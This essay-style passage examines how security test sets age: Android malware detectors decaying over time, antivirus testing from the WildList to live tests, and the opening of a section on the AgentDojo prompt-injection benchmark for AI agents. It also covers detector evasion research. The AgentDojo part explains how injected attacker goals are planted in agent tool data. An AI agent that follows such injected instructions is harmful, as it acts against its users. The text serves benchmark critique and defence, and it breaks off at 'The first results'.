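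The usual test in this field was ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles the apps, divides them into ten equal parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Drebin scored 0.85 this way. But malware comes in families, groups of programs that share much of their code, so shuffling lets a detector train on later members of the families it is tested on, as it did with spam campaigns. A real detector from 2014 could not have trained on a family that first appeared in 2017.

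One of Kan and colleagues' three conditions for a realistic test is that every training app must be older than every test app. When they tested Drebin on apps both older and newer than its training data, its F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.47 in the realistic setting. They expected this, since a detector trained on one variant of an old malware family will probably detect the others. An agent benchmark that tests new models on old attacks gives the defender the same advantage.

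The second condition is that the benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by noticing an Android function that didn't exist when the malware was written. This mistake can raise or lower the detector's score. It raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 in the 2019 version, for which Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, but lowered it to 0.30 in the extended study.

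The third condition is a realistic share of malware in the test, which Kan and colleagues put at about 10% for Android. Suppose a detector catches half of all malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps. On 1,000 apps of which 10% are malicious, it makes 50 correct detections and 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.51. If 90% are malicious, the same detector makes 450 correct detections and only 5 false alarms, and its F1 rises to 0.66.

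### Area Under Time

A single F1 for four years of apps would hide any decay within those years. Kan and colleagues therefore calculate F1 separately for each month and summarise the monthly scores with a measure they call Area Under Time (AUT):

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (F(k) + F(k + 1)) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

F(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results, which gives the area under the curve on a scale from 0 to 1.

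Suppose a detector scores 0.80, 0.70, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30 in five successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40. The AUT is the mean of these four averages, 0.54.

AUT makes it easy to compare two detectors over the same period, but it doesn't measure how fast a detector decays. The same five scores in reverse order would also give 0.54, even though that detector would have improved. To see how a detector aged, one has to look at shorter windows.

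### Four years with a frozen detector

Drebin, trained on the apps of 2014 and never updated, had an AUT of 0.50 over the next 48 months. In three-month windows, its AUT was as follows:

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 2016 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 2017 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
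| 2018 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

The drop from 0.85 to 0.50 compares two ways of testing, though people often quote it as a decline over time. Drebin never scored 0.85 on later apps. It started at 0.75 on those apps, lower partly because cross-validation had also given it several times as much training data. Its score then fell to 0.41 in months 22–24 and 0.31 in the next three months, partly recovered to 0.55 in the summer of 2018, and later fell to 0.14.

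Kan and colleagues don't explain the recovery. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022), which tested detectors on apps from 2016 to 2019, notes that an old behaviour can become popular again and suddenly make an old detector perform better. Some of the movement may also be noise. The archive collected few apps in late 2016, and Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, count only 75 for December of that year in what appears to be the same dataset. A half-life describes the curve poorly, because the score fell below half its starting value in early 2017, rose back above that level by the summer and ended below it.

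The choice of starting year also matters. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested it on the next, getting one-year AUTs of 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. Another detector, MalScan, ranged from 0.42 to 0.83. Chow and colleagues call this variation "temporal luck". Because of it, the result from following a single frozen detector for several years is one sample from a wide range. The apps of 2018 weren't especially hard to classify, since Drebin scored 0.80 on them when trained on 2017 apps, about twice what it scored when trained on 2014 apps.

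A short test can also mislead about which detector ages better. In the 2019 version of the study, which stopped at the end of 2016, a neural network that used Drebin's features seemed to age better than Drebin. In the extended study, the network also scored higher in 2016 (0.55 against 0.51), but it scored lower in 2017 (0.35 against 0.39), and the two were almost equal over all four years.

Decay was slower on other platforms. A detector for Windows programs, trained on the first three months of 2017, had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months, and one for PDF files had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks. But ten weeks is very short, and programs in the Windows dataset were labeled malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged them, which probably left out the harder cases.

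### LAMDA and API Graph

The longest record comes from Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), whose *LAMDA* dataset contains just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for a first test, and then tested them on later years. For comparison, they ran the same types of detector on an older dataset, API Graph, which covers 2012 to 2018. The table shows the F1 of LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

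| Test | LAMDA: apps from | F1 | API Graph: apps from | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2013 and December 2014 | 0.97 | 2013 | 0.86 |
| Near | 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 2014 | 0.67 |
| Far | 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 2015–2018 | 0.68 |

On LAMDA, the detector's score fell by half. The first figure is slightly too high, because the training data covered most of 2014 and so included apps newer than the test apps from December 2013. The later figures are averages over years with very different scores, with a standard deviation of 0.28 in the near test and 0.27 in the far one. Since the near test covers only two years, a spread of that size implies an F1 of about 0.87 in one year and 0.31 in the other. Haque and colleagues report a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017, so the detector apparently worked well two years after training and badly the year after that. Scores rose again from 2019 to 2022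 and fell sharply in 2024.

On API Graph, the same method lost 0.19 in the first step and nothing after that, partly because of how Haque and colleagues divided the two datasets. The first API Graph test used apps from the year after training, so some decay had happened before the first measurement. The last API Graph apps were also only six years newer than the training data, compared with eleven years for LAMDA.

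The datasets also have different shares of malware, with nine benign apps for every malicious one in API Graph and a target of equal numbers in LAMDA. Haque and colleagues couldn't find enough malware for 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the share dropped in those years, which lowers F1 even if the detector is no worse. But this can't be the main cause of the lower F1, because the percentage of malware that the detector missed doesn't depend on the mix, and it rose from under 2% to 51% in the near test and 64% in the far one.

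To find out why detectors do so well on API Graph, Chow and colleagues compared it with the dataset from 2014 to 2018 on which Drebin had done so poorly. Both datasets met all three of *TESSERACT*'s conditions. But almost all the benign apps in API Graph came from Google Play, while 82% of the malware came from VirusShare, a collection of malware samples, so a detector can score well by recognising where an app came from.

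To test how much the source of the apps could matter, Chow and colleagues built training sets with benign apps from one group of app stores and malware from another. Drebin scored 0.90 on test apps with the same arrangement, but 0.08 when they swapped the sources. It scored 0.78 when all the apps came from Google Play, which is presumably a better measure of what it had learned about malware.

API Graph also includes only malware that at least 15 antivirus engines flagged, so its malware is easier to recognise. When Chow and colleagues resampled API Graph with a threshold of two engines, the AUT of one modern detector over the last 18 months fell from 0.84 to 0.68. New malware families steadily replaced old ones in the dataset from 2014 to 2018, but API Graph showed no clear trend of this kind. The way researchers collect a dataset can therefore make it look as if malware hardly changes.

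The harder datasets may still be wrong. Kan and colleagues dated apps by a timestamp inside the file, which attackers can alter. According to Chow and colleagues, Android's development tools have also removed this timestamp by default since 2016. Kan and colleagues had checked about 25,000 apps against the dates when VirusTotal first received them, and the dates always matched. But apps from 2017 and 2018 that kept a usable timestamp may not be typical. Chow and colleagues also criticise LAMDA for not correcting the biases they found. On their own dataset of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, Drebin's average AUT was only 0.43.

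All these detectors examine an app's file without running it. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found in *McNdroid* that detection based on behaviour also got worse on later apps, though one might expect a program's behaviour to change more slowly than its code. They described each of 858,859 apps by its file contents, by what it did in a test environment and by which parts of its code call which others. LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.36 with file contents, from 0.85 to 0.25 with behaviour and from 0.92 to 0.30 with code structure. Combining all three helped in the most distant years, but F1 still fell to 0.48.

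*Moirae* (2026) reports much steadier accuracy from a team of AI agents that examine an app's behaviour without training on labelled apps. The team's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while one conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. However, the system dates from 2026, so its language models were probably trained on text about malware from 2021. If so, the test breaks the rule that training data must predate test data, and it can't show how the system would do on malware that appears after its models were trained.

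### About a hundred features

Because Drebin's score is a simple sum, one can work out which features make it decay. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, did this with the apps from 2014 to 2016. For each feature they multiplied two numbers:

δ(j) = w(j) × m(j)

As before, w(j) is the feature's weight. m(j) is the slope of the straight line that best fits the feature's monthly frequency in malware. Their product is how much the feature raises or lowers the average malware score each month.

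The address of Google's home page, for example, had a weight of −0.44 because benign apps contained it more often. Its frequency in malware was growing by 4.9 percentage points a month, which lowered the average malware score by about 0.02 a month (−0.44 × 0.049). Another feature, a response to the user unlocking the phone, counted strongly towards malware (+0.80), but its frequency in malware was falling by 2.6 points a month, which lowered the average score by almost the same amount.

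Of the 465,608 features, roughly 100 caused most of the decay, and the rest had values close to zero. The average score of malware fell steadily and dropped below the threshold after ten months. Angioni and colleagues calculated the slopes from the training year alone, so a developer could have identified these features before the detector was deployed.

Angioni and colleagues then trained versions of Drebin that couldn't give large weights to the 100 worst features. The ordinary version caught 76% of malware at first, 29% in month 16 and 45% in month 21. The strictest new version caught less at first, under 70%, but decayed more slowly, staying mostly between 50% and 60% until it fell to 36% near the end. They tested only linear detectors that examine file contents, and a neural network's decay may be spread over many more features.

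They suggest that malware authors were adding features of benign apps and dropping suspicious ones. That is plausible, but the calculation can't show why the features changed. Several of the 20 features they list belong to advertising libraries, which app developers add, update and replace for commercial reasons.

### Changes in benign apps and changes in malware

Much of the drift in Android apps is unrelated to security, because Google changes the operating system and developers adopt new libraries. Most of the measurements don't show the rise in false alarms that would have occurred if benign apps had changed enough to look suspicious to an old detector. In LAMDA, the share of benign apps that LightGBM wrongly flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, while the share of malware it missed rose to 64%. Angioni and colleagues found that the average score of benign apps stayed almost constant.

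Some tests did find more false alarms on later apps. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* trained detectors on apps from 2012 to 2015 and tested them on apps from the next four years. Most produced more false alarms as well as more misses. Drebin's false alarms in *TESSERACT* also increased, from 596 (about 1% of benign apps) in the first two test years to 2,605 (about 2%) in the next two, although Kan and colleagues saw no obvious decay on benign apps.

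The published counts give Drebin an F1 of about 0.62 over the first two years combined and about 0.40 over the last two. By a rough estimate, the later figure would have been about 0.44 if false alarms had stayed at 1%, or about 0.58 if recall had stayed at its earlier level instead. Missed malware therefore explains most of the fall, and changes in benign apps have only a small direct effect.

However, malware can change for reasons other than detectors. *TIF* (2025) counts the turnover of malware families as natural drift, not evasion. In its data, a family called Dowgin was common in the training period and gradually disappeared afterwards. Malware also uses the same Android functions and libraries as other apps, so it changes when those functions and libraries change. Hardly anyone had a reason to evade a research detector like Drebin, which protected no phones. The decay in these studies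 probably comes from a mixture of ordinary software change, turnover among criminals and evasion of commercial products. A detector that attackers wanted to evade might decay faster.

### What retraining recovers and what it costs

Kan and colleagues also tested several ways of keeping Drebin up to date. In most of them, each month an analyst labels the apps that Drebin classifies with the least confidence, and Drebin trains on those apps before the next month.

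| Share of each month's apps labelled | Labels over 48 months | AUT over 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave almost half the improvement of labelling all of them. Even full monthly retraining didn't bring Drebin back to the 0.85 it scored in cross-validation, because each month brought malware it hadn't seen.

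Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can check 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, checking 1% of the sample takes about half a day's work each month, and checking all of it takes 52 days' work each month, more than one such company can do. The real market is far larger than the sample. *DRMD* (2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 new apps a day on Google Play, and even 1% of those would be 100 a day, more than the company could check. *CITADEL* (2025) tries to reduce the need for manual checking by letting a detector learn from unlabelled apps as well.

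Automatic labels take less work to produce but longer to become reliable. According to Kan and colleagues, VirusTotal verdicts settle about a year after an app appears. Their monthly retraining used settled verdicts, which nobody would have had at the time, so a detector in real use would probably gain less from retraining.

A detector can also set aside the apps it is unsure about and judge only the rest. This raised Drebin's AUT to just 0.54 and left 29,391 apps for someone to check.

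### Updating a detector and hardening it

Retraining on new apps teaches a detector to recognize current malware, but McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, found that it barely makes deliberate evasion more difficult. Their program, also called REPLICANT, learns by trial and error how to alter malicious apps so that they still work but a detector classifies them as harmless. Against seven types of detector, it got 78.8% of malware through within twenty attempts, with access only to each detector's verdicts.

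McFadden and colleagues then gave some detectors monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps over three years of apps. They put others through adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the detector and trains it on the altered apps that evade it. The table gives the average AUT on ordinary apps and the average success rate of *REPLICANT*'s attacks over the same period, first for an attacker with full access to the detector and then for one who sees only its verdicts.

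| Maintenance | AUT on ordinary apps | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training once | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training once, then monthly updates | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly updates that include altered apps | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly updates nearly doubled the detectors' score on ordinary apps but left them with almost no defence against *REPLICANT*. Adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks but barely slowed the decay, and ordinary updates afterwards undid part of the protection. Detectors did well against both ordinary apps and attacks only when the defender kept training them on new apps and altered ones. A good score on recent malware is therefore weak evidence that a detector can withstand an attacker who adapts, and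 a detector that resists evasion may still miss most new malware.

The two problems aren't completely separate, because old detectors were also easier to evade. The attack in *REPLICANT* evaded detection with 70% of malware from the detectors' training period, 89% of malware from two years later and 95% from three years later.

The very low success rates in the table come from attackers who had learned their methods before the hardening and didn't change them. In a separate test, an attacker with full access to the hardened detectors still succeeded 9.9% of the time. McFadden and colleagues also hardened detectors against only half of the available alterations. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but an attacker with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time.

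## How antivirus testers moved away from fixed virus collections

Malware authors try to evade commercial antivirus products, not research detectors like Drebin, and vendors keep updating their products in response. The laboratories that test these products first used fixed collections of known viruses. They have spent decades moving away from them because vendors learned what was in the collections and users encountered different malware.

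### The WildList and the VB100 award

By the early 1990s researchers knew of thousands of viruses, but only a small share seemed to be infecting anyone. According to Kaspersky, the antivirus researcher Joe Wells started the WildList in July 1993 to record which viruses were causing infections. Volunteers, most of them employed by antivirus companies, sent in samples from real infections. Vesselin Bontchev's 1999 conference paper *The WildList—Still Useful?* describes a main list of viruses that at least two volunteers had reported and a supplementary list of those with a single report. Testers generally used only the main list.

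Virus Bulletin's *The WildList* (February 1995) warns readers not to treat it as a list of currently common viruses, because it did not account for how common each virus was.

Virus Bulletin, a British magazine with its own testing laboratory, based its VB100 award on the WildList. Its *VB100 Procedures* explains that to win the award, a product had to detect everything on the list and raise no false alarms on a set of clean files. This was a reasonable rule for a short list of viruses that were all known to be infecting people's computers.

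### Why a list that changed every month still went stale

The WildList was never frozen. Its compilers published a new edition nearly every month, which is far more often than most agent benchmarks change, but each edition was old when it appeared. Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, found that it usually came out about 40 days after the end of the month it covered. A virus reported on 1 May 2007 was therefore about 70 days old when the May list appeared in July. Some testers then used a list that was already three months old, to give vendors time to add detections, so their samples could be five months old. (Marx and Dessmann worked for AV-Test, a German laboratory that competed with the WildList's owner.)

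Virus Bulletin used more recent editions of the list, but vendors still had time to prepare. *VB100 December 2008* (2008) used the September list, which came out a few weeks before the deadline for submitting products. The gap between the list's release and the deadline was only three days in early 2010. In *VB100 comparative review on Windows 7 Pro 64-bit* (2015), it was a week. The testers considered this "ample time" for vendors to get their detection in order.

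In the notation introduced earlier, with *t* in months, such a test measured roughly *a*(*t* − 2, *t*), which is how well today's product handles malware from two months ago. Users needed to know *a*(*t*, *t*), which is how well it handles today's malware. The difference matters little if malware changes slowly, but by 2007 vendors were updating their products every few hours.

Vendors also influenced what went on the list. Marx and Dessmann estimated that only 10% to 15% of the listed reporters were independent of antivirus companies, and they speculated that a company would avoid reporting a virus its own product missed. Bontchev had already described a case consistent with this. The ColdApe virus sent a taunting email to the editor of *Virus Bulletin* whenever it spread, so the editor knew of hundreds of infected sites. Many of the victims were customers of two large vendors, but after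 almost 15 weeks, neither vendor's reporters had reported the virus.

Most infections never reached the list. The Groov virus uploaded a file to the server of Bontchev's employer each time it copied itself. Bontchev inferred from several hundred thousand uploads that it had infected tens of thousands of machines, but the company had received only two reports with a sample attached. In May 2007, 11 of the 84 reporters named on the list reported anything.

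It was also hard to tell when a virus should come off the list. For years, the organisers asked reporters which viruses they had *not* seen in the past eight months. Hardly anyone could remember, so old entries stayed almost indefinitely. A lack of reports didn't prove that a virus had died out, either. When reports of a virus called Cascade had nearly stopped, the researcher Alan Solomon released a version of his antivirus product that could no longer remove it, and reports poured in. Cascade had been spreading all along, but users hadn't mentioned it because their software removed it. An old attack that nobody reports may have died out, or current defences may be stopping it. If they are, and the attack is removed from a test, nobody would notice if those defences got worse.

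Another problem was that the WildList's definition of malware covered only programs that copy themselves, while criminals were moving to trojans, which don't. Marx and Dessmann cite one vendor's estimate that trojans made up 83% of newly discovered malware in the first half of 2007. The WildList gained an average of 36 entries a month in 2005 but only 20 a month in early 2007. Over a slightly longer period, the number of new malicious files reaching AV-Test rose from about 10,000 a month to about 225,000. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one list entry can cover thousands of files, but anyone who judged the threat by the WildList's growth would have thought it was shrinking.

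### What full marks concealed

In 1999 the list contained two or three hundred of the more than 43,000 known viruses. Bontchev complained that nearly every product scored close to 100%, so users couldn't tell the good products from the adequate ones. One large vendor had announced that it would concentrate on the listed viruses and treat the rest as secondary.

Virus Bulletin's review of 60 products in April 2010 shows how much a perfect score could hide. Hawes (2010), in *VB100*, reports results on the WildList alongside results on other malware, including trojans that the laboratory had gathered over about a month. These are the first five products in alphabetical order:

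| Product | WildList viruses detected | Recent trojans detected | False alarms | VB100 award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnitum Outpost | 100% | 89% | 0 | yes |
| AhnLab V3 | 100% | 52% | 0 | yes |
| Alwil avast! | 100% | 98% | 0 | yes |
| Arcabit ArcaVir | 100% (99.86% when files were opened) | 51% | 6 | no |
| Authentium Command | 100% | 85% | 4 | no |

AhnLab and avast! both won the award, although AhnLab missed nearly half of the recent trojans and avast! missed 2%. Authentium failed because it flagged four harmless files, one of them an installer for Adobe Reader. ArcaVir also raised false alarms, and it missed one file because its real-time scanner skipped some types of file. False alarms and skipped file types are real defects, but they have little to do with how well a product copes with new malware.

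Many products failed. eWeek reported that 17 of 37 missed the award in one round on Windows Vista, including products from McAfee, Sophos and Trend Micro. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory that competes with Virus Bulletin, still called such tests easy to pass. It attributed most failures to problems such as false alarms, very old viruses that were still on the list, and some vendors' lack of access to the official sample collection. Seltzer (2008), in *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*, found that many people in the industry derided the list as an outdated burden.

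Defenders of the award replied that it certified a minimum standard. Version 1.2 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* also describes it this way and says the test is unsuitable for comparing products or judging how well they protect users in practice. Bontchev, though a critic of the list, had similarly argued that only products that caught every listed virus were worth testing further.

This is a good defence of the test, but not of vendors printing the award on their boxes as a sign of quality. It also gives a reason to keep old items. In Microsoft's figures for July 2007, several variants of two old email worms, Netsky and Bagle, were still among the most active email threats, because computers that were still infected kept sending them out. Marx and Dessmann, who wanted to change almost everything else about the WildList, agreed that such worms should stay on it.

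### Testing on malware from after the cutoff

A retrospective test measures how well a product detects malware that its vendor hasn't yet seen, which the WildList couldn't do. The tester updates every product on a chosen day and saves that version. Over the following days, the tester collects new malware and scans it with the saved versions. A product can detect these files only through general rules, such as those that look for a resemblance to older malware or a suspicious structure. The tester also has to count false alarms, because otherwise a product that flagged every file would get full marks.

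This is the frozen detector of the Android studies, applied to commercial products and over days instead of years. AV-Comparatives published such tests for years, and four of them had these results:

| Products frozen on | New malware from | Samples | Products | Share detected or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2010 | 11–18 February | 27,271 | 20 | 11–63% |
| 16 August 2010 | 17–24 August | 23,237 | 15 | 37–62% |
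| 7 March 2014 | shortly afterwards | 1,200 | 13 | 57–98% |
| 3 March 2015 | shortly afterwards | 1,463 | 12 | 47–99% |

The 2010 results are the most useful because AV-Comparatives tested the same 20 products on older malware and then on new malware. The products detected between 81.8% and 99.6% of the 1,224,732 samples in *File Detection Test February 2010* (2010), with an average of 96%. Most of those samples had been circulating within the previous eight months. The products detected an average of 43% of the new malware in *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010).

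The ranking also changed. PC Tools detected 98.7% of the older malware and Microsoft detected 96.3%, but on the new malware PC Tools detected 17% and Microsoft 59%. Anyone who chose between them using the results for older malware would have picked the product that detected far less of the new malware.

Part of the drop may be due to a difference in internet access. In the test on older malware, some products could look up suspicious files on their vendors' servers. Without an internet connection, Panda's detection rate in that test fell from 99.2% to 73.3%. If the May test ran offline, as later ones did, Panda's 63% on new malware is only about 10 points below the comparable figure. Most of the other products had no separate offline figure. The two reports also give different dates for the products' last update, 3 February and 10 February, so the newest samples were between 8 and 15 days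 newer than that update.

Vendors had been able to study the older malware and write detections for it, but not for the new samples, so much of the loss could occur as soon as the updates stop. A test with a single waiting period also can't show whether detection would keep falling in the second week or the tenth. The result therefore doesn't establish that antivirus products had a half-life of about a week.

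Virus Bulletin's RAP test, short for "reactive and proactive", used malware from the three weeks before the product submission deadline and the week after it. In the April 2010 review, each week had between 8,000 and 9,000 samples. Hawes describes scores dropping sharply in the final week for Agnitum and avast!, but declining gradually across the weeks for Authentium. When Virus Bulletin introduced the test in April 2009, vendors scored from 8.0% to 94.7%, according to Microsoft, which scored 80%.

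Retrospective results were easy to misread from one test to the next because vendors could opt out. Between the two 2010 tests, the lowest score rose from 11% to 37% and the average of all entrants rose from 43% to 54%. But five vendors that had scored below 40% in the first test opted out of the second, AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2010* (2010). The average for the 15 products that took part in both tests rose from 49% to 54%, so about half the apparent improvement in the overall average came from weaker products leaving.

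The higher scores of 2014 and 2015 also have other explanations. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), the testers ran any malware that a product had failed to recognise and gave credit if the product then stopped it from doing harm. They also used only one sample of each variant. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) had said that this sampling method, together with a collection period of about one day, made detection rates higher than before.

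The testers gave half credit when a product asked the user what to do, as some did. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), Emsisoft blocked 777 of 1,463 samples by itself, asked about 667 and missed 19, for a score of 76%. Its score would have ranged from 53% if users always answered wrongly to 99% if they always answered correctly.

Vendors objected that their products couldn't use the vendors' online services during tests. AV-Comparatives called this objection a "marketing excuse". By the time a test was finished, vendors would have added most of the samples to their online blacklists, so a connected product would be recognising malware its vendor already knew. In 2014, AV-Comparatives also found that some products that relied on these services still missed some of the samples several weeks later. New malware could therefore remain effective against a fully updated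 product for weeks, though the report doesn't give the share of samples that did.

Taking part was optional, and by 2015 AV-Comparatives ran the test only if enough vendors signed up. Its index of *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists none after that year. Virus Bulletin also dropped RAP, which its methodology changelog describes as obsolete.

### Many files, few attacks

A collection of files goes out of date especially fast if attackers can easily produce new ones. Marx and Dessmann describe how malware writers changed a few bytes of an existing program or compressed it differently so that no exact signature would match it. Malware writers could also keep adjusting a program until antivirus products no longer detected it, then release it. They often used a Trojan for one attack and then replaced it. A tester who received such a file a month later would be testing products against something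 that users were unlikely to encounter again.

Some viruses changed themselves every time they spread. For its April 2010 review, Virus Bulletin made 2,500 copies of one such virus, Virut, from a single original and checked that each could infect other files. A product had to detect all 2,500 to win Virus Bulletin's award. This tested whether the vendor understood how Virut changes, which testing with a single stored copy could not have done.

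Even in the 1990s, short-lived variants escaped the WildList. Bontchev explains that viruses in Word documents often mutated by accident inside one company, spread quickly there and disappeared once the vendor sent an update, sometimes within hours. Usually only one WildList reporter saw such a variant, so it never reached the part of the list that testers used.

AV-Test was receiving about 7,500 new malicious files a day in 2007. AV-Comparatives later reported receiving up to 300,000 a day. These figures measure how quickly new files appeared, not how long each one stayed in use, and the number of attack methods didn't necessarily grow at the same rate.

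Duplicates can also distort a score. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 files in a set are slight variations on one program, and the other 100 are all different programs. A product that recognises only the repeated program would score 90%, while one that recognises all the others but misses that one would score 10%. AV-Comparatives therefore groups similar files before choosing its samples, and built one test of about 38,000 samples this way. Collections of prompt injections that mostly repeat one attack may need the same treatment.

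Antivirus products are not fully independent of each other. Marx and Dessmann report that quite a few companies added detections for files without analysing them, because enough competitors already flagged them. If several companies copy one vendor's mistake, a majority of engines can end up flagging a harmless file. This weakens labels based on a count of engines, such as the threshold of four that Kan and colleagues used for Android apps. It could also shorten the useful life of a test sample, since vendors can copy a detection without learning how the malware works.

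Many products shared technology openly. Avanquest's entry in the April 2010 review combined engines from Sunbelt and Agnitum. Bitdefender and eScan had identical detection rates in all three of AV-Comparatives' 2010 tests, which suggests that they also shared an engine. A review of 60 products may therefore test far fewer than 60 separate detection methods.

### How laboratories test now

In 2007, researchers from most of the large antivirus companies met testers at a workshop in Reykjavik. Randy Abrams of the vendor ESET wrote afterwards that almost everyone there agreed the WildList no longer measured how well a product protects its users. Vendors and testers then formed the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008.

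The current VB100 test follows version 1.3 of AMTSO's Testing Protocol Standard. Under the test plan (Virus Bulletin, 2025), the laboratory notifies vendors at least ten days before a test so they can send a new version of the product and check that it is set up properly. Testing begins on the first working day of the month. The testers then check the samples again, discard unsuitable ones and send each vendor a preliminary report. Vendors have at least a week to dispute it before publication. Virus Bulletin also promises to treat all products equally, disclose conflicts of interest and say how the test is funded.

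These commitments concern fairness and don't limit how old a sample may be. Virus Bulletin addressed sample age separately by replacing the WildList. According to its *VB100 FAQs*, the malware now comes mainly from threats the laboratory itself recently encountered. Version 1.4 of the *VB100 Methodology*, since superseded, specified 1,000 to 2,000 malicious samples and 100,000 clean files. If the laboratory had to share samples with a vendor to solve a technical problem, it could postpone that vendor's test until it had a set the vendor hadn't seen. After the test, vendors received a list of the samples they had missed.

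Virus Bulletin also dropped its all-or-nothing rule. Under version 1.4, a product passed if it detected at least 75% of the malware and raised false alarms on no more than 0.05% of clean files. Grades ran from D at 75% to A+ at 99.5%. A certificate expired 180 days after the product's last pass, so a vendor couldn't keep advertising an old result. As of 2026, Virus Bulletin tests each product every three months by default.

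VB100 still checks only whether a product recognises a malicious file without running it. Vendors had told eWeek that tests should use computers connected to the internet, because their products consult online lists of dangerous websites and harmless programs. In its live tests, AV-Comparatives gave each product its own connected computer and used it to visit web addresses that were spreading malware at the time (AV-Comparatives, 2015). The testers updated the product before each test case. This comes close to measuring *a*(*t*, *t*), and vendors can't prepare for the samples in advance because nobody has chosen them yet.

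But a live test is harder to repeat. The malicious site may be gone the next day, and vendors may have blocked it by then. If a product scores 98% one year and 96% the next, the product may have got worse or the malware may have become harder to detect. The WildList at least let two laboratories try to run the same test, though Bontchev found that they didn't always succeed. Virus Bulletin once reported that his company's product had missed a listed virus called One_Half, when the testers had used a different variant of it.

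AV-Comparatives keeps a large set of files as well as live web addresses. In its *Malware Protection Tests*, held every March and September, testers run any file that a product doesn't recognise at first, with internet access, to see if the product stops it later. The Polish laboratory AVLab also runs the malware. In its *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026), each sample arrives through a browser, and testers time how long the product takes to detect and deal with it. AVLab's top certificate requires a product to block at least 99.6% of the malware, so even with current samples the best products score close to 100%.

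## AgentDojo from 2024 to 2026

AgentDojo plays much the same role in agent security as the WildList once did in antivirus testing. Developers report their scores on it, researchers use it to compare defences, and most of them run the attacks that came with it. Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released it in June 2024.

### The original design

AgentDojo has four simulated environments, each with its own data and tools. It pairs every user task with every injected goal in the same environment, which gives 629 cases.

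| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injected goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, restaurants, car rental) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo's simulated environments change as the agent acts, so sending an email updates the mailbox and making a payment updates the account. A small program checks afterwards whether the attacker's goal was met. An earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, gave the model one prepared tool result, so it couldn't show whether a hijacked agent would go on to finish the attacker's task.

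Some of the data contains placeholders for attacks. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, and AgentDojo uses that list to put injections where the agent will look. Otherwise many attacks would fail only because the agent never opened the email that contained them. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the agent each injected goal as an ordinary request, to check whether it can be achieved at all.

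### What "dynamic" meant

Debenedetti and colleagues called AgentDojo dynamic partly because agents work through several steps in it, and each tool call can change what they find next. They also designed it so that anyone can add tasks, defences or attacks, arguing that security changes too quickly for a static benchmark to be much use. A new attack is a short function that takes the attacker's goal and returns a text for each placeholder.

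However, the attacks supplied with AgentDojo are fixed templates with a few blanks to fill in, so anyone who runs the benchmark unmodified is using a static test set. The paper's data card lists the benchmark's unsuitable uses, which include judging an agent or a defence by the default attacks alone, without a thorough adaptive attack.

Many people did so anyway. A full run cost about $35 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, required no skill at writing attacks, and gave a number that people could compare with everyone else's. *AutoDojo* fairly calls AgentDojo "inherently static" because of its attacks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* also fairly contrasts it with static benchmarks because of its environments.

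The data card also promised harder tasks once the existing ones became too easy, but gave no timetable.

### The first results

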